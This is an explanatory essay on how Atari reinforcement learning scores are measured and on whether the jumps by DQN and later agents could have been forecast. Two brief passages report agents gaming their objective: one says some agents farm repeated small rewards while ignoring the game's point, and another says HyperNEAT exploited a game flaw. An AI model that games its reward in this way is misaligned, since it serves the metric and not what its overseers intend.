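# Were the capability jumps of game-playing reinforcement learning agents predictable in advance?

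## How Atari scores are measured and how forecasts are judged

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Games suit this method because their scores can serve as the reward. In 2012, learning programs played most games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, poorly. By 2020, Agent57, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, had beaten a human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in the standard test suite. In the years between, other programs had beaten professionals at Go and at the strategy game StarCraft II. Some people wrote down forecasts during this period, so we can check how much of the progress was predicted. The answer depends on what an Atari score measures and what makes a forecast good.

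### Learning from a score

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is whatever it interacts with. At each step, the agent observes the environment, picks an action, and receives a new observation and a reward. In Atari, the reward is normally the number of points gained since the previous frame (one image of the game screen). The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each available action in every situation. An episode is one playthrough, from reset to the end of the game, and the agent's score for the episode is the plain sum of its rewards.

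During training, though, most agents maximise a slightly different sum, in which later rewards count for less. If the rewards are R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, the agent tries to maximise R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that agents trained this way generally get better undiscounted scores. But discounting also makes them give little weight to distant rewards. DQN, the agent with which DeepMind made the first large jump in Atari scores in 2015, used γ = 0.99 and made one decision every four frames, or 15 a second. For DQN, a point that arrives seven seconds later is worth about a third of a point now, and one that arrives a minute later is worth about a ten-thousandth.

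An agent also has to explore, since it cannot learn the value of an action it has never tried. DQN explored in about the simplest way possible. With some probability it took a random action, and otherwise it took the action with the highest estimated value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) reports that this probability started at 100% and fell to 10% over the first million steps. This method works when random joystick movements occasionally earn a point, but in some games they almost never do.

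### The Arcade Learning Environment

Atari games became the field's common benchmark through free software. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced an interface to an emulator of the console that turns each game into a reinforcement learning problem. The agent receives the screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and sends back one of 18 joystick actions. The software reads the points and detects the end of the game. The console had 128 bytes of working memory and ran at 60 frames a second, and the emulator can run its games up to a hundred times faster.

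Bellemare and colleagues wanted to test general competence, so they avoided picking games to suit a method. They started with the 381 Atari 2600 games listed on Wikipedia on 12 July 2012. They kept games that had their own Wikipedia page, had a single-player mode and ran in the emulator, excluding prototypes and adult titles. They drew 50 test games at random from the remaining 123. Five more games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders) were for training. Researchers were to tune their methods on those five and only then run them on the 50 test games, ideally once.

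Later researchers were less strict about how they chose games and whether they kept training and test games separate. DeepMind tested DQN on 49 of these 55 games, and van Hasselt and colleagues added eight to reach the 57 that became standard. The total rose by only two because six of the eight (Defender, Phoenix, Pitfall, Solaris, Surround and Yars' Revenge) were not among the original 55, and the new set left out four of the originals (Carnival, Elevator Action, Journey Escape and Pooyan). Machado and colleagues found researchers tuning their methods on the whole suite, in some cases separately for each game. Choosing games at random allows results on the suite to generalize to other Atari games, and tuning on the test games weakens that inference.

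### The human benchmark

A raw Atari score means little without knowing what a person would get, so scores are usually compared with those of a professional games tester, which DeepMind published alongside DQN's. *Atari early* (Grace, 2020) quotes the test conditions. The tester used the same emulator as the agents, with the sound off and no pausing, saving or reloading. After about two hours of practice on each game, the tester played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each, and the human score is the average over those episodes. By comparison, DQN trained on 200 million frames per game in van Hasselt and colleagues' experiments, which is about 39 days of continuous play at the console's normal speed.

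This benchmark, which critics have since called too low, could easily have been lower if it had been based on a beginner's scores. In 2012 Bellemare and colleagues reported scores for a beginner who had never played an Atari 2600 game. On Seaquest the beginner averaged 156 points, while DeepMind's professional averaged 20,181.8. The best learning agent of 2012 scored 665, so its margin over random play was more than ten times the beginner's and about 3% of the professional's.

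The measurement "from random play upwards" is the human-normalised score, on which nearly all later comparisons rest:

human-normalised score = 100% × (agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

Random play gets 0% and the tester gets 100%. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, random play scored 1.7, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN's normalized score is therefore (401.2 − 1.7) ÷ (31.8 − 1.7), or about 1,327%. In Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game, random play scored 0, the tester 4,366.7 and DQN 0, so DQN's normalized score is 0%.

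Very large percentages are often due as much to a human score close to random play as to a high agent score. On Video Pinball, the tester scored 17,297.6 and random play scored 16,256.9. DQN's 42,684 was about two and a half times the tester's score but normalises to more than 2,500%, because the tester did only slightly better than random play.

The percentages are also less comparable across papers than they look, partly because the human scores vary. For Asteroids, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) lists a human score of 47,388.7, while van Hasselt and colleagues list 13,156.7. An agent that scored 10,000 would be at 20% by the first figure and 75% by the second. Test conditions matter at least as much. Over the same 49 games, van Hasselt and colleagues report a median score for DQN of 93.5% in five-minute episodes from the ordinary start of the game, and 47.5% in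 longer episodes starting from positions a human expert had reached. Anyone who draws a trend line through published scores has to check that they come from the same test.

### Mean and median

With 57 percentages per agent, researchers need a summary, and they mostly use the mean (the average) or the median (the middle value once the scores are in order). The two can tell very different stories. Take an invented suite of five games:

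| | Game A | Game B | Game C | Game D | Game E | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0% | 40% | 90% | 130% | 1,300% | 312% | 90% |
| Doubles its score on E | 0% | 40% | 90% | 130% | 2,600% | 572% | 90% |
| Makes a breakthrough on A | 80% | 40% | 90% | 130% | 1,300% | 328% | 90% |

The original agent is below human level on three of the five games, but its mean is still 312% because of game E. Further improvement on E raises the mean to 572%. The median doesn't change, which is why many researchers prefer it; Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, describe it as the most common summary for the suite. In real results, DQN's mean over 49 games was 241.1%, while its median was 93.5%. In 2012, one of the methods that Bellemare and colleagues tried had a far higher mean than its rivals, entirely because of its result on a single game, Zaxxon.

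The last row of the table shows a problem for forecasting. Going from zero to 80% on a game where every earlier agent had failed might well be the most important advance of the year, but it does not change the median and raises the mean by only a twentieth. On the real suite, the median is the 29th of 57 scores, so an agent could score zero on 28 games and still have a median well above human level.

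### What a forecast can be about

A forecaster might predict the aggregate score, for instance that the best median will pass 200% by some year. Trend extrapolation, which means fitting a line or curve to past scores and extending it, suits this kind of forecast best. Two other kinds of forecast predict when an agent will first beat the tester at a particular game, such as Montezuma's Revenge, and what strategy an agent will use.

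Aitchison and colleagues collected published results for 62 algorithms and looked for small sets of games that could stand in for the whole suite. Scores on just five games were enough to estimate the 57-game median to within about 10%. But those scores poorly predicted results on the hard-exploration games, in which random play almost never reaches a reward. This suggests that even a forecaster who predicted the median perfectly would have known rather little about when agents would succeed at those games.

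An agent's score alone does not show what strategy produced it. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) describes how DQN learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the Breakout wall, so that the ball went through and knocked out bricks from behind. Someone could have forecast DQN's score of 1,327% exactly without foreseeing the tunnel. Machado and colleagues warn that in some games an agent can maximise its score by collecting the same small rewards over and over while ignoring what people would consider the point of the game.

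### Grading probabilities

The Brier score is the usual grade for forecasts that attach a probability to a yes-or-no event. It is the average of (p − o)² over all the forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In a 2016 survey, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked machine learning researchers when it would be feasible for AI to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026 (Grace). If Agent57's result in 2020 counts as a yes, the 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, much worse than the 0.25 from always guessing 50%. If no lab had managed it by 2021, the same forecast would have scored 0.01. The 50% forecast for 2026 scores 0.25 either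 way.

Squaring the error encourages forecasters to report the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but announces p, their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p = q. Events to which someone correctly assigns 10% still happen one time in ten, and each time the forecaster scores 0.81, so that score alone does not show that the researchers were bad forecasters. It takes many forecasts to tell poor judgment from bad luck.

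Judging a forecast also requires deciding whether the event happened, which is called resolution and depends on the question's wording. The survey question covered "all Atari games", whereas Agent57 played 57 out of several hundred. The survey defined "feasible" as something one of the best-resourced labs could do within a year if it chose to, so resolution depends on what a lab could have done. Grace concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible by April 2020, partly because most of the 57 games came from a near-random draw, so success on them should extend to the rest. Grace counted 50 such games, but four had dropped out, leaving 46, which makes little difference to the argument. The conclusion seems right, but it is a judgment. Other forecasts are too vague to resolve. When Bellemare and colleagues launched the suite in 2012, they called competence across Atari games a goal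 "attainable in a short time-frame", which could have meant three years or fifteen.

### Measuring a jump

Trend extrapolations usually come without probabilities, so they need another measure of surprise. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures it in years. It divides the progress since the last data point by the earlier annual rate, then subtracts the years that actually passed. The result is the size of the discontinuity, which AI Impacts calls "substantial" at ten years or more and "large" at a hundred or more.

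Suppose the best median score is 20% in year 0, 60% in year 4 and 200% in year 6 (the figures are invented). A straight line through the first two points rises 10 percentage points a year. At that rate, the final gain of 140 points should take 14 years but takes two, a discontinuity of 12 years. An exponential curve on which scores triple every four years fits the first two points equally well. On that curve, the rise from 60% to 200% should take about 4.4 years, so the discontinuity is only about 2.4 years, well short of the threshold.

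Two data points are too few to determine which curve is right. AI Impacts leans towards an exponential curve in ambiguous cases, and it calls a jump "robust" only if a researcher judges it to be a clear departure from an established trend. That standard is hard to meet for Atari scores because the suite dates only from 2012 and every trend on it is short.

Jumps of this size are not especially rare in technology, at least in trends picked because they seemed likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends picked this way, and 20 of them had at least one jump of ten or more years of progress. Chess, the obvious comparison for game-playing programs, had no jump that large between 1984 and 2018. The 2007 chess jump that AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses as an illustration amounted to a bit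 over five years of progress.

The method works for an aggregate score but fails on a game like Montezuma's Revenge. While every agent scores zero, the past rate of progress is also zero, so any first score above zero counts as an infinite number of years of progress.

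## 2012 to 2015: the first large jump in scores

Bellemare and colleagues published the first scores across the Atari suite in 2012. Programs that learned from play mostly did badly, while programs that looked ahead by trying out moves in the emulator did well without any learning. DeepMind presented DQN in December 2013 and extended it in February 2015. It was the first learning program to come close to a professional's scores on most of the games it played.

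### The 2012 baselines

The 2012 learners used features, which are yes-or-no facts about the screen that researchers choose in advance. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Machado and colleagues, 2016) describes the simplest set. It divides the screen into 224 tiles and records whether each of the console's 128 colours appears in each tile, which gives 28,672 features. A linear learner has one weight per feature for each action, and it estimates the discounted points an action will lead to by adding up that action's weights for the features that are present. A second set added pairs of features, a third was designed to pick out objects and their speeds, and a fourth compressed the screen by hashing.

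After 5,000 episodes of training per game, the results were mostly poor. In Breakout, the best of the four sets averaged 5.2 points, against 1.7 for random play and 31.8 for the professional tester. In Pong, where the first player to 21 wins, the learners lost by about 19 points. The median human-normalised score across the 49 games that DQN later played was about 11%, using the best of the four sets for each game. The learners beat the tester on six of the 49 games, but some of the tester's scores on those six were easy to beat. In Boxing, the tester averaged only 4.3 points, against 0.1 for random play.

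Before each move, the search programs saved the state of the game, used the emulator to try many sequences of moves from that point, and then picked the move that had turned out best. The better of the two search methods, UCT, spends more of its tries on sequences that have already scored well. It scored 290,700 on Asterix, where the best learner managed 987 and the tester 8,503. On Seaquest it scored 5,132 to the best learner's 665. UCT matched or beat the tester's scores, which DeepMind published later, on 33 of the 49 games.

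The search agent also needed about 15 seconds to choose each action, and it could simulate future play, which neither a human player nor an ordinary learning agent can do. But its scores gave forecasters a hint. Looking a short way ahead was enough to match a professional on most of these games, so the learning agents' low scores did not mean that the games required deep planning.

### How DQN works

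*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described the first version of the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned features from the pixels instead of using hand-built ones.

The network's input is the last four frames the agent has seen, each converted to greyscale and reduced to 84 by 84 pixels. Several frames together show motion that a single frame can't, such as the direction of the ball in Breakout.

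A convolutional neural network turns these 28,224 numbers into one estimate for each available action. The first layers slide small filters across the image. Each filter is a grid of weights that responds to a particular pattern, such as the end of a paddle, wherever it appears on the screen. The later layers combine these responses across the whole screen. The 2013 network had two layers of filters, and the 2015 network had three, with about 1.5 million weights in total.

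Each output is an estimate of Q(s, a), the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible from then on. Nobody supplies the correct values, so the network has to learn from its own later estimates, using a rule called Q-learning. Suppose the agent takes action a in situation s, receives reward r and arrives in situation s′. The target for its estimate is then

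y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the squared error, (y − Q(s, a))². If the network valued a move at 5, and the move earned one point and led to a screen whose best action the network also values at 5, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. The estimate for that move therefore rises a little. If the move ended the game, the target is just r. Over millions of updates, value spreads backwards from the moments when points arrive to the moves that led there.

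Researchers had good reasons to doubt that this would work. Mnih and colleagues cite earlier research showing that Q-learning combined with a neural network can diverge, meaning that its estimates grow without limit instead of settling. Most researchers had stayed with linear methods for that reason.

One remedy was experience replay. The program stores the last million transitions (situation, action, reward, next situation) and trains on batches of 32 drawn from them at random. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a network trained on them in order would learn the same thing again and again. The agent's current behavior would also determine what it trained on next, so an agent that mostly moved left would train mostly on the left side of the screen. Drawing from a long memory reduces both problems, and it lets the 2015 version use each transition about eight times on average.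 When DeepMind switched replay off, performance deteriorated severely, according to Kumaran and Hassabis.

The 2015 version added a target network, an older copy of the network that the program uses only to compute the target y. Without this copy, every update to the weights would also change the target for the next update. The program refreshes the copy every 10,000 steps, so the target stays fixed between refreshes.

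During training, the program clips rewards, counting any gain as +1 and any loss as −1. This allows the same learning rate to work in games whose scores differ a thousandfold, but it also gives the agent the same reward for a 10-point target as for a 1,000-point one. DeepMind used the same settings for all seven games in the 2013 paper, except that the agent processed every third frame in Space Invaders instead of every fourth, because the game's lasers blink and didn't appear in every fourth frame.

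Most of these parts were old. Q-learning and experience replay date from around 1990. In 2005 Martin Riedmiller, who later worked on DQN, published a method for training neural networks with Q-learning. It reprocessed its whole data set at each update, which required too much computation for millions of frames.

### Seven games, then 49

Mnih and colleagues trained DQN for 10 million frames on each of seven games. They compared it with the 2012 linear learners and with "contingency", a variant from the same year that added features for the parts of the screen the player controls.

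| Game | Random | Linear, 2012 | Contingency, 2012 | DQN, 2013 | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 996 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 5.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 129 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −19 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 614 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 665 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 268 | 581 | 3,690 |

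DQN beat both linear methods on all seven games and the human on three. It was furthest behind the human on Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which Mnih and colleagues attributed to those games requiring strategies that extend over long periods.

For the 2015 results, DeepMind enlarged the network, increased training to 200 million frames per game and covered 49 games. Training took about a week per game on one graphics processor. The median score was 93.5%, up from about 11% for the best linear learners of 2012. On a few games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, DQN scored at or near zero.

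DeepMind called this human-level control, and its headline count was of games on which DQN reached at least 75% of the tester's score. The count depends heavily on that threshold:

| Share of the tester's score | Games reached by the best 2012 linear learner | Games reached by DQN, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 37 |
| 75% | 7 | 29 |
| 100% | 6 | 23 |
| 200% | 3 | 14 |

DQN was human-level on more than half of the 49 games with the threshold at 75%, but on slightly fewer than half with the threshold at 100%. Some scores were also very close to the threshold. On Time Pilot, DQN averaged 5,947 points to the tester's 5,925, with a standard deviation of 1,600 over 30 episodes, so a second test could easily have put DQN below the tester.

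The comparison with humans also depends on which human scores are used. On Space Invaders, the 2015 DQN scored 1,976, which beat the tester's 1,652 but was far below the human score of 3,690 in the 2013 paper. The 2015 agent beat the 2015 tester on four of the seven original games (Beam Rider, Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders), but it would have beaten the 2013 human scores only on Breakout and Pong. The 2013 human scores are medians and the 2015 ones are averages, which may explain some of the difference but surely not a factor of two.

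Liang and colleagues raise other problems with the 2015 evaluation. DeepMind reported only one training run per game, so nobody could tell a typical result from a lucky one. It also tested each agent every 4 million frames and reported the best version, which hides any later collapse in performance. On Up 'n Down, many runs of Liang and colleagues' own agent improved steadily, then collapsed and never recovered. DQN was also told which joystick actions had an effect in each game, and its training episodes ended whenever it lost a life. The 2012 learners had neither advantage. These choices probably inflated DQN's scores somewhat, but they seem very unlikely to account for a rise from 11% to 93.5%.

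### Was it a discontinuity?

AI Impacts' method requires an earlier rate of progress, and there was hardly one to use for DQN. The linear and contingency scores both date from 2012, and the contingency learner trained for twice as many episodes, so part of the difference between them may be due to the extra training.

To get a rate at all, suppose that the two sets of scores were a year apart, and that DQN arrived a year and a half after the second. The size of the 2013 jump then looks like this:

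| Game | Years gained, straight-line trend | Years gained, exponential trend |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 201 | 22 |
| Pong | 17 | undefined (negative scores) |
| Seaquest | 15 | 9 |
| Enduro | 9 | 4 |
| Beam Rider | 2 | 0 |
| Q*bert | 1 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | undefined (scores had fallen) | undefined (scores had fallen) |

With a straight-line trend, three of the seven games pass the ten-year threshold, and Breakout passes the hundred-year one. With an exponential trend, only Breakout passes ten years. If the two sets of scores were only six months apart, the earlier rate doubles and nearly all of these figures shrink by more than half. It seems unwise to read much into any of these numbers, because the same agent was about two centuries ahead of the trend on one game and roughly on trend on another.

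The median is no better, since it has only one earlier value, 11% in 2012. If learners took one year to climb from zero to 11%, then at that rate the rise to 93.5% by early 2015 would have taken about five years longer than it did. If they took two years, the difference is about twelve years, which would count as substantial. But researchers had been working on reinforcement learning for decades and on Atari only briefly, so it's unclear which starting date to use.

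The answer also depends on which programs belong in the series. If the series includes search programs, the number of games played at the tester's level fell from 33 to 23 with DQN. Another candidate is HyperNEAT, which evolves neural networks by selection and mutation. Using a hand-built object detector, it reached 52 points on Breakout and 19 on Pong in its best single episodes, both above the human scores in the 2013 paper. Its strategies often relied on memorising a fixed sequence of moves that exploited a flaw in the game, whereas DQN had to cope with random disturbances to its play, so there are decent grounds for leaving HyperNEAT's results out.

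DQN was clearly much better than any earlier program that learned to play from the screen. But the jump does not count as robust in AI Impacts' sense, because a handful of scores from a benchmark less than two years old do not establish a trend.

### Could it have happened earlier?

Liang and colleagues asked how much of DQN's advantage came from deep learning and how much came from a few sensible assumptions that were built into its network but missing from the 2012 learners. They added those assumptions to a linear learner one at a time.

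The first was that relative position matters more than absolute position. The 2012 features could record a red pixel in the top left tile and a yellow one below it, but a learner had to relearn the same fact for every other place on the screen. The new features recorded only that a yellow pixel was three tiles below a red one somewhere on the screen. With the same 5,000 episodes of training, the new learner beat all four of the 2012 feature sets on 41 of 53 games. In Pong, the result went from a loss by about 19 points to a win by about five.

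The second addition compared the current screen with the one five frames earlier, which gave the learner information about movement. The third grouped touching pixels of the same colour into "blobs", a crude way to detect objects. The final feature set, called Blob-PROST, had about 115 million possible features, but only a small fraction ever appeared. Liang and colleagues trained this learner for 200 million frames, the same number DeepMind had used for DQN.

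| Agent | Training per game | Median score over 49 games |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the four 2012 feature sets | 5,000 episodes | 11% |
| Relative positions only | 5,000 episodes | 39% |
| Blob-PROST | 200 million frames | 62% |
| DQN | 200 million frames | 93.5% |

Test conditions differ between the rows, and DQN's score comes from its best version, so the true gap between the last two rows may be smaller. Liang and colleagues trained Blob-PROST 24 times on each game. Its middle run beat DQN's single run on 21 of the 49 games, and its best run beat it on 32. They conclude that Blob-PROST is competitive with DQN but probably slightly worse overall.

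DQN and Blob-PROST were good at different games. DQN scored 57,997 on the shooting game Star Gunner, where Blob-PROST averaged 1,228. On Frostbite, Blob-PROST averaged 3,390 and DQN scored 328.

Blob-PROST also needed much less computing power than DQN. On an ordinary desktop processor it ran at 280 to 1,500 frames a second, so a full training run would take between one and a half and eight days. DQN ran at about 20 frames a second on the same hardware, or nearly four months per game, and needed a graphics processor to be practical. Blob-PROST's learning algorithm, Sarsa, dates from 1994. So more than half of the rise in the median could probably have been achieved in 2012, and the rise from 11% to 39% needed neither a neural network nor any more play.

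Liang and colleagues designed their features after DQN's success and modelled them on its network, whereas in 2012 nobody knew which of the many possible features would work. That is a fair reason to credit DQN, and Liang and colleagues say they do not want to diminish it. The difference between hand-designed and learned features also matters for later results, because same-coloured blobs suit the simple graphics of a 1977 console, while a network that learns its own features could in principle be used on other kinds of image.

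The objection matters less for forecasting, though. The 2012 scores were low partly because few people had worked on the problem and had tried only a few methods. A trend in published scores reflects only what researchers have tried, and on a new benchmark that can be far below what existing methods could achieve. A forecaster who used the 11% figure to judge how hard Atari was for a learning program would have badly overestimated the difficulty, even without any breakthrough in deep learning.

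### Did anyone see it coming?

No dated or numerical forecast of Atari scores from before December 2013 has come to light, although one may well exist in an old blog post or mailing list. Bellemare and colleagues came closest when they wrote, without giving a date or a method, that general competence at Atari was attainable in a short time-frame but would require "new technological breakthroughs".

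Experts seem to have thought otherwise, at least about neural networks. The best-known success in the area was TD-Gammon, a program from the early 1990s that taught itself backgammon with a small neural network and reached the level of the best human players. Attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers went less well. Mnih and colleagues describe a widespread belief that the approach worked only in backgammon, perhaps because the dice forced the program to explore. In his textbook *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) recalls that games researchers widely considered neural networks too slow and too inaccurate to be useful, and that master's theses kept confirming it. He calls the 2013 result a shock. This is one specialist's memory from several years later, and people may exaggerate how surprised they were, but it fits with how few researchers were using neural networks on Atari at the time.

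At the end of 2012, someone could still have made a case for optimism. Neural networks had just produced large improvements in image and speech recognition, and the Atari learners' weakness was in reading the screen. Computers had also improved for two decades since TD-Gammon. Mnih and colleagues give both points as reasons for trying the method. DeepMind's researchers presumably thought it had a reasonable chance of working, since they spent time and money on it, but they published no probability in advance that anyone could now check against the results.

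## 2015 to 2018: rising scores and the forecasts drawn from trend lines

The best median score on the Atari suite rose from 79% in early 2015 to 434% by the end of 2017, mostly through modified versions of DQN. For the first time, there were enough scores on the suite to draw a trend line, and researchers soon began making forecasts.

### Better learning from the same amount of play

DQN tends to overestimate how well it will do. Its target relies on the largest of several imperfect estimates for the next action. If four actions are all truly worth 5 and the network's estimates are 4, 5, 5 and 6, the largest is 6. The target is then too high, and later updates pass the error back to earlier moves. Double DQN, from September 2015, chooses the next action with the current network but takes that action's value from the target network, the older copy of the weights that DQN already kept:

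y = r + γ Q_old(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q_new(s′, a)

If the older copy doesn't make the same mistake, it will value the chosen action at about 5. With every other setting unchanged, van Hasselt and colleagues raised the median score over 49 games from 47.5% to 88.4% when play started from positions that human experts had reached. Tuning the settings for the new rule raised the median to 116.7%. The gains varied a lot by game, with scores rising from 54% to 111% on Zaxxon and from 17% to 397% on the basketball game Double Dunk.

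Double DQN only partly fixed the overestimation, because its two networks are copies of each other and share many of their errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reports that Double DQN still overestimates in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. A variant that overestimated less in 42 of the 57 games scored 31% higher on average across the middle half of the scores, so the 2015 idea was still producing gains ten years later.

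DQN draws past transitions from its replay memory at random, including many from which it has little left to learn. Prioritised replay, the next change, draws a transition more often when the network's estimate was far from the target. The probability is proportional to the size of that error raised to a power, often 0.5. With that power, a transition with an error of 4 is drawn twice as often as one with an error of 1. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) reports that this raised DQN's median score over 49 games from 48% to 106%. Added to Double DQN, it raised the 57-game median from 111% to 128% and made learning about twice as fast.

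In many situations it hardly matters what the player does. In the driving game Enduro, for example, steering matters only when another car is close. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore split the end of the network in two. One part estimates V(s), the value of the situation, and the other estimates A(s, a), the advantage of each action over the others. The network then combines them:

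Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − average of A(s, a′) over all actions a′

Without the subtraction, the network could add any amount to V and take it away from A without changing Q, so neither part would have a definite meaning. The split helps because each experience improves the estimate of V, which all actions share. In a small test maze with five actions, the duelling network learned about as fast as an ordinary one. It learned faster than the ordinary one when Wang and colleagues added five or fifteen actions that did nothing.

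A3C, from early 2016, replaced the replay memory with many copies of the agent playing at the same time, which also gives the network varied data. A3C learns a policy directly, together with an estimate of each situation's value, and makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the estimate. It also uses multi-step targets, which add up several real rewards before relying on an estimate, so a single update can carry information about a reward back several moves. A3C trained for four days on 16 ordinary processor cores, without a graphics processor (GPU).

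*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) introduced UNREAL, an agent that added extra learning tasks to A3C. One task was to change the pixels in each part of the screen as much as possible, and another was to predict whether the next frame would bring a reward. These tasks train the layers that process the screen even when the game gives no points. UNREAL reached a median of 250%, but with settings chosen separately for each game.

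Distributional learning, from 2017, replaced the single estimate for each action with a set of probabilities. An action that earns 10 points half the time and nothing otherwise has the same average as one that always earns 5, so DQN values them equally. The distributional agent C51 assigns a probability to each of 51 possible totals, which gives the network more to learn from each transition.

### Rainbow and Ape-X

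*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six improvements to DQN that had been developed separately by mid-2017. Five were double Q-learning, prioritised replay, the duelling network, multi-step targets and distributional learning. The sixth, noisy networks, replaces DQN's random moves with adjustable noise in the network's weights, which the agent can learn to turn down in situations it knows well. Rainbow's median score was 223%. It took 7 million frames, and less than ten hours, to match the score DQN reached after 200 million frames.

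It was fairly safe to predict that the combination would beat its parts, but harder to predict by how much. Adding up the separate gains from five components, excluding multi-step targets, gives a median of about 298%. The actual figure was 75 points lower because the components' benefits partly overlapped. Hessel and colleagues removed the components one at a time and found that prioritised replay and multi-step targets mattered most. Removing double Q-learning, which had nearly doubled the median in 2015, now made little difference. They suggest this was because Rainbow restricted its estimates to between −10 and +10, which already limited overestimation.

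*Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) introduced Ape-X, which kept four of Rainbow's six components, dropped distributional learning and noisy networks, and greatly increased the amount of play. On each game, 360 copies of the agent played at once, together producing about 50,000 frames a second. The copies made random moves at different rates, from less than 0.1% of the time to 40%. Each copy calculated how surprising its own transitions were and sent them to a shared memory, and a single GPU trained the network on the most surprising ones.

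Ape-X collected 22.8 billion frames per game in five days, 114 times as many as Rainbow. That is about 12 years of play at the console's normal speed. The copies of the agent produced transitions faster than the GPU could use them, so the average transition was used in training less than once, compared with about eight times for DQN. Ape-X's median human-normalized score across games was 434%.

Horgan and colleagues also tested whether the extra play was responsible. On six games, they increased the number of copies from 8 to 256 without changing the network or the number of updates, and scores rose steadily. They then ran 32 copies and entered each transition in the memory eight times, which refreshed the memory as fast as 256 copies would. The scores did not match those from 256 copies, so the agent seems to have needed more varied experience, not just more recent experience.

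### The scores side by side

Two test conditions were common by this time, and *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), a public collection of AI results, labels each Atari score with its condition. In the "no-op" condition, the game starts normally, but the agent first does nothing for a random number of moves, up to 30. In the "human starts" condition, the agent takes over from a position that an expert had reached. This is usually harder because the agent may never have been there. The medians below are for 57 games and come from Hessel and colleagues and Horgan and colleagues.

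| Agent | Date | Median, no-op | Median, human starts | Frames per game | Hardware and time per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | February 2015 | 79% | 68% | 200 million | 1 GPU, 9.5 days |
| Double DQN | September 2015 | 117% | 110% | 200 million | 1 GPU, about 10 days |
| Double DQN + prioritised replay | November 2015 | 140% | 128% | 200 million | 1 GPU, about 10 days |
| Double DQN + duelling | November 2015 | 151% | 117% | 200 million | 1 GPU, about 10 days |
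| Duelling + prioritised replay | by early 2016 | 172% | 115% | 200 million | 1 GPU, 9.5 days |
| A3C | early 2016 | none | 117% | sources disagree | 16 cores, 4 days |
| UNREAL (tuned per game) | November 2016 | 331% | 250% | 250 million | 16 cores |
| C51 | 2017 | 178% | 125% | 200 million | 1 GPU, 10 days |
| Rainbow | October 2017 | 223% | 153% | 200 million | 1 GPU, 10 days |
| Ape-X | late 2017 | 434% | 358% | 22,800 million | 376 cores and 1 GPU, 5 days |

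Whether scores rose steadily depends on the column. Without UNREAL, the best no-op median rose every year, though hardly at all between early 2016 and autumn 2017. From human starts, the 128% reached in November 2015 remained the best score for almost two years.

The individual entries are also uncertain. *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (2016) gives A3C a median of 58.3% from human starts, half the figure in the table. Aitchison and colleagues found a later paper in which Rainbow scored 147% instead of 223%, probably because the test settings were different. They also estimate that renting the computing for one run of Rainbow over the whole suite would cost between about $11,000 and $36,000. Of the 17 algorithms with full results on the website they used, only one came from outside Google and DeepMind. So anyone who extrapolated these scores was relying largely on the results one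 company chose to produce and publish.

### The forecast for 2016

The best record of forecasts about these scores is *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* by Miles Brundage (2018), an AI policy researcher who published predictions and then graded them. In April 2016, he plotted the best published medians and means and extended each with a straight line and an exponential curve. In May, he wrote that if progress was fairly predictable, the best no-op median would be "in the vicinity of 190-250%" by the end of the year.

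Such numbers come from extending the trend. If the 172% in the table is dated to April 2016, the median had risen 93 percentage points in the 14 months since DQN. A straight line at that rate reaches 225% by the end of 2016, and an exponential curve reaches 268%.

In January 2017 Brundage judged that the forecast had been "about right", because two new DeepMind papers were roughly at the bottom and top of his range. One was evidently UNREAL, at 250%. The other seems to have been PGQL, the agent in *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning*, which added a Q-learning step to A3C. But PGQL's median was 145.6%, well below 190%, even though that figure uses the best of five runs on each game.

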